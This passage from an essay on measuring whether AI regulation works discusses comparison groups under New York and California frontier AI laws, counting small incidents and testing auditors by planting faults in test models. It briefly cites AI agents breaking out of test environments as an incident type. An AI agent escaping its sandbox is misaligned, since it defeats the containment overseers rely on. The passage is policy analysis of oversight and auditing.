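A comparison group would also be hard to find. New York's frontier AI law starts a year after California's, but researchers can't simply compare companies in the two states during that year, because the same few companies sell the same models in both and will probably follow the stricter rule everywhere. Janßen and colleagues had this problem with the GDPR, which applies to any app that handles Europeans' data, wherever its developer works.

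Researchers can instead count smaller incidents, such as AI agents breaking out of a test environment. A drop in these after a new rule is encouraging, though companies might just be reporting fewer of them. If small and large incidents have different causes, a drop in small ones is also weak evidence that large ones have become less likely.

Some parts of a rule can be tested directly. A regulator could secretly plant faults in a test model and ask auditors to find them. If one group of auditors found nine out of ten and another found four, the regulator would learn which group to hire and whether mandatory audits were worth paying for. It could run this test before any disaster and repeat it with each new generation of models. But the regulator would have to choose the faults, so the test would measure only how well auditors find the kinds of danger that somebody has already imagined.
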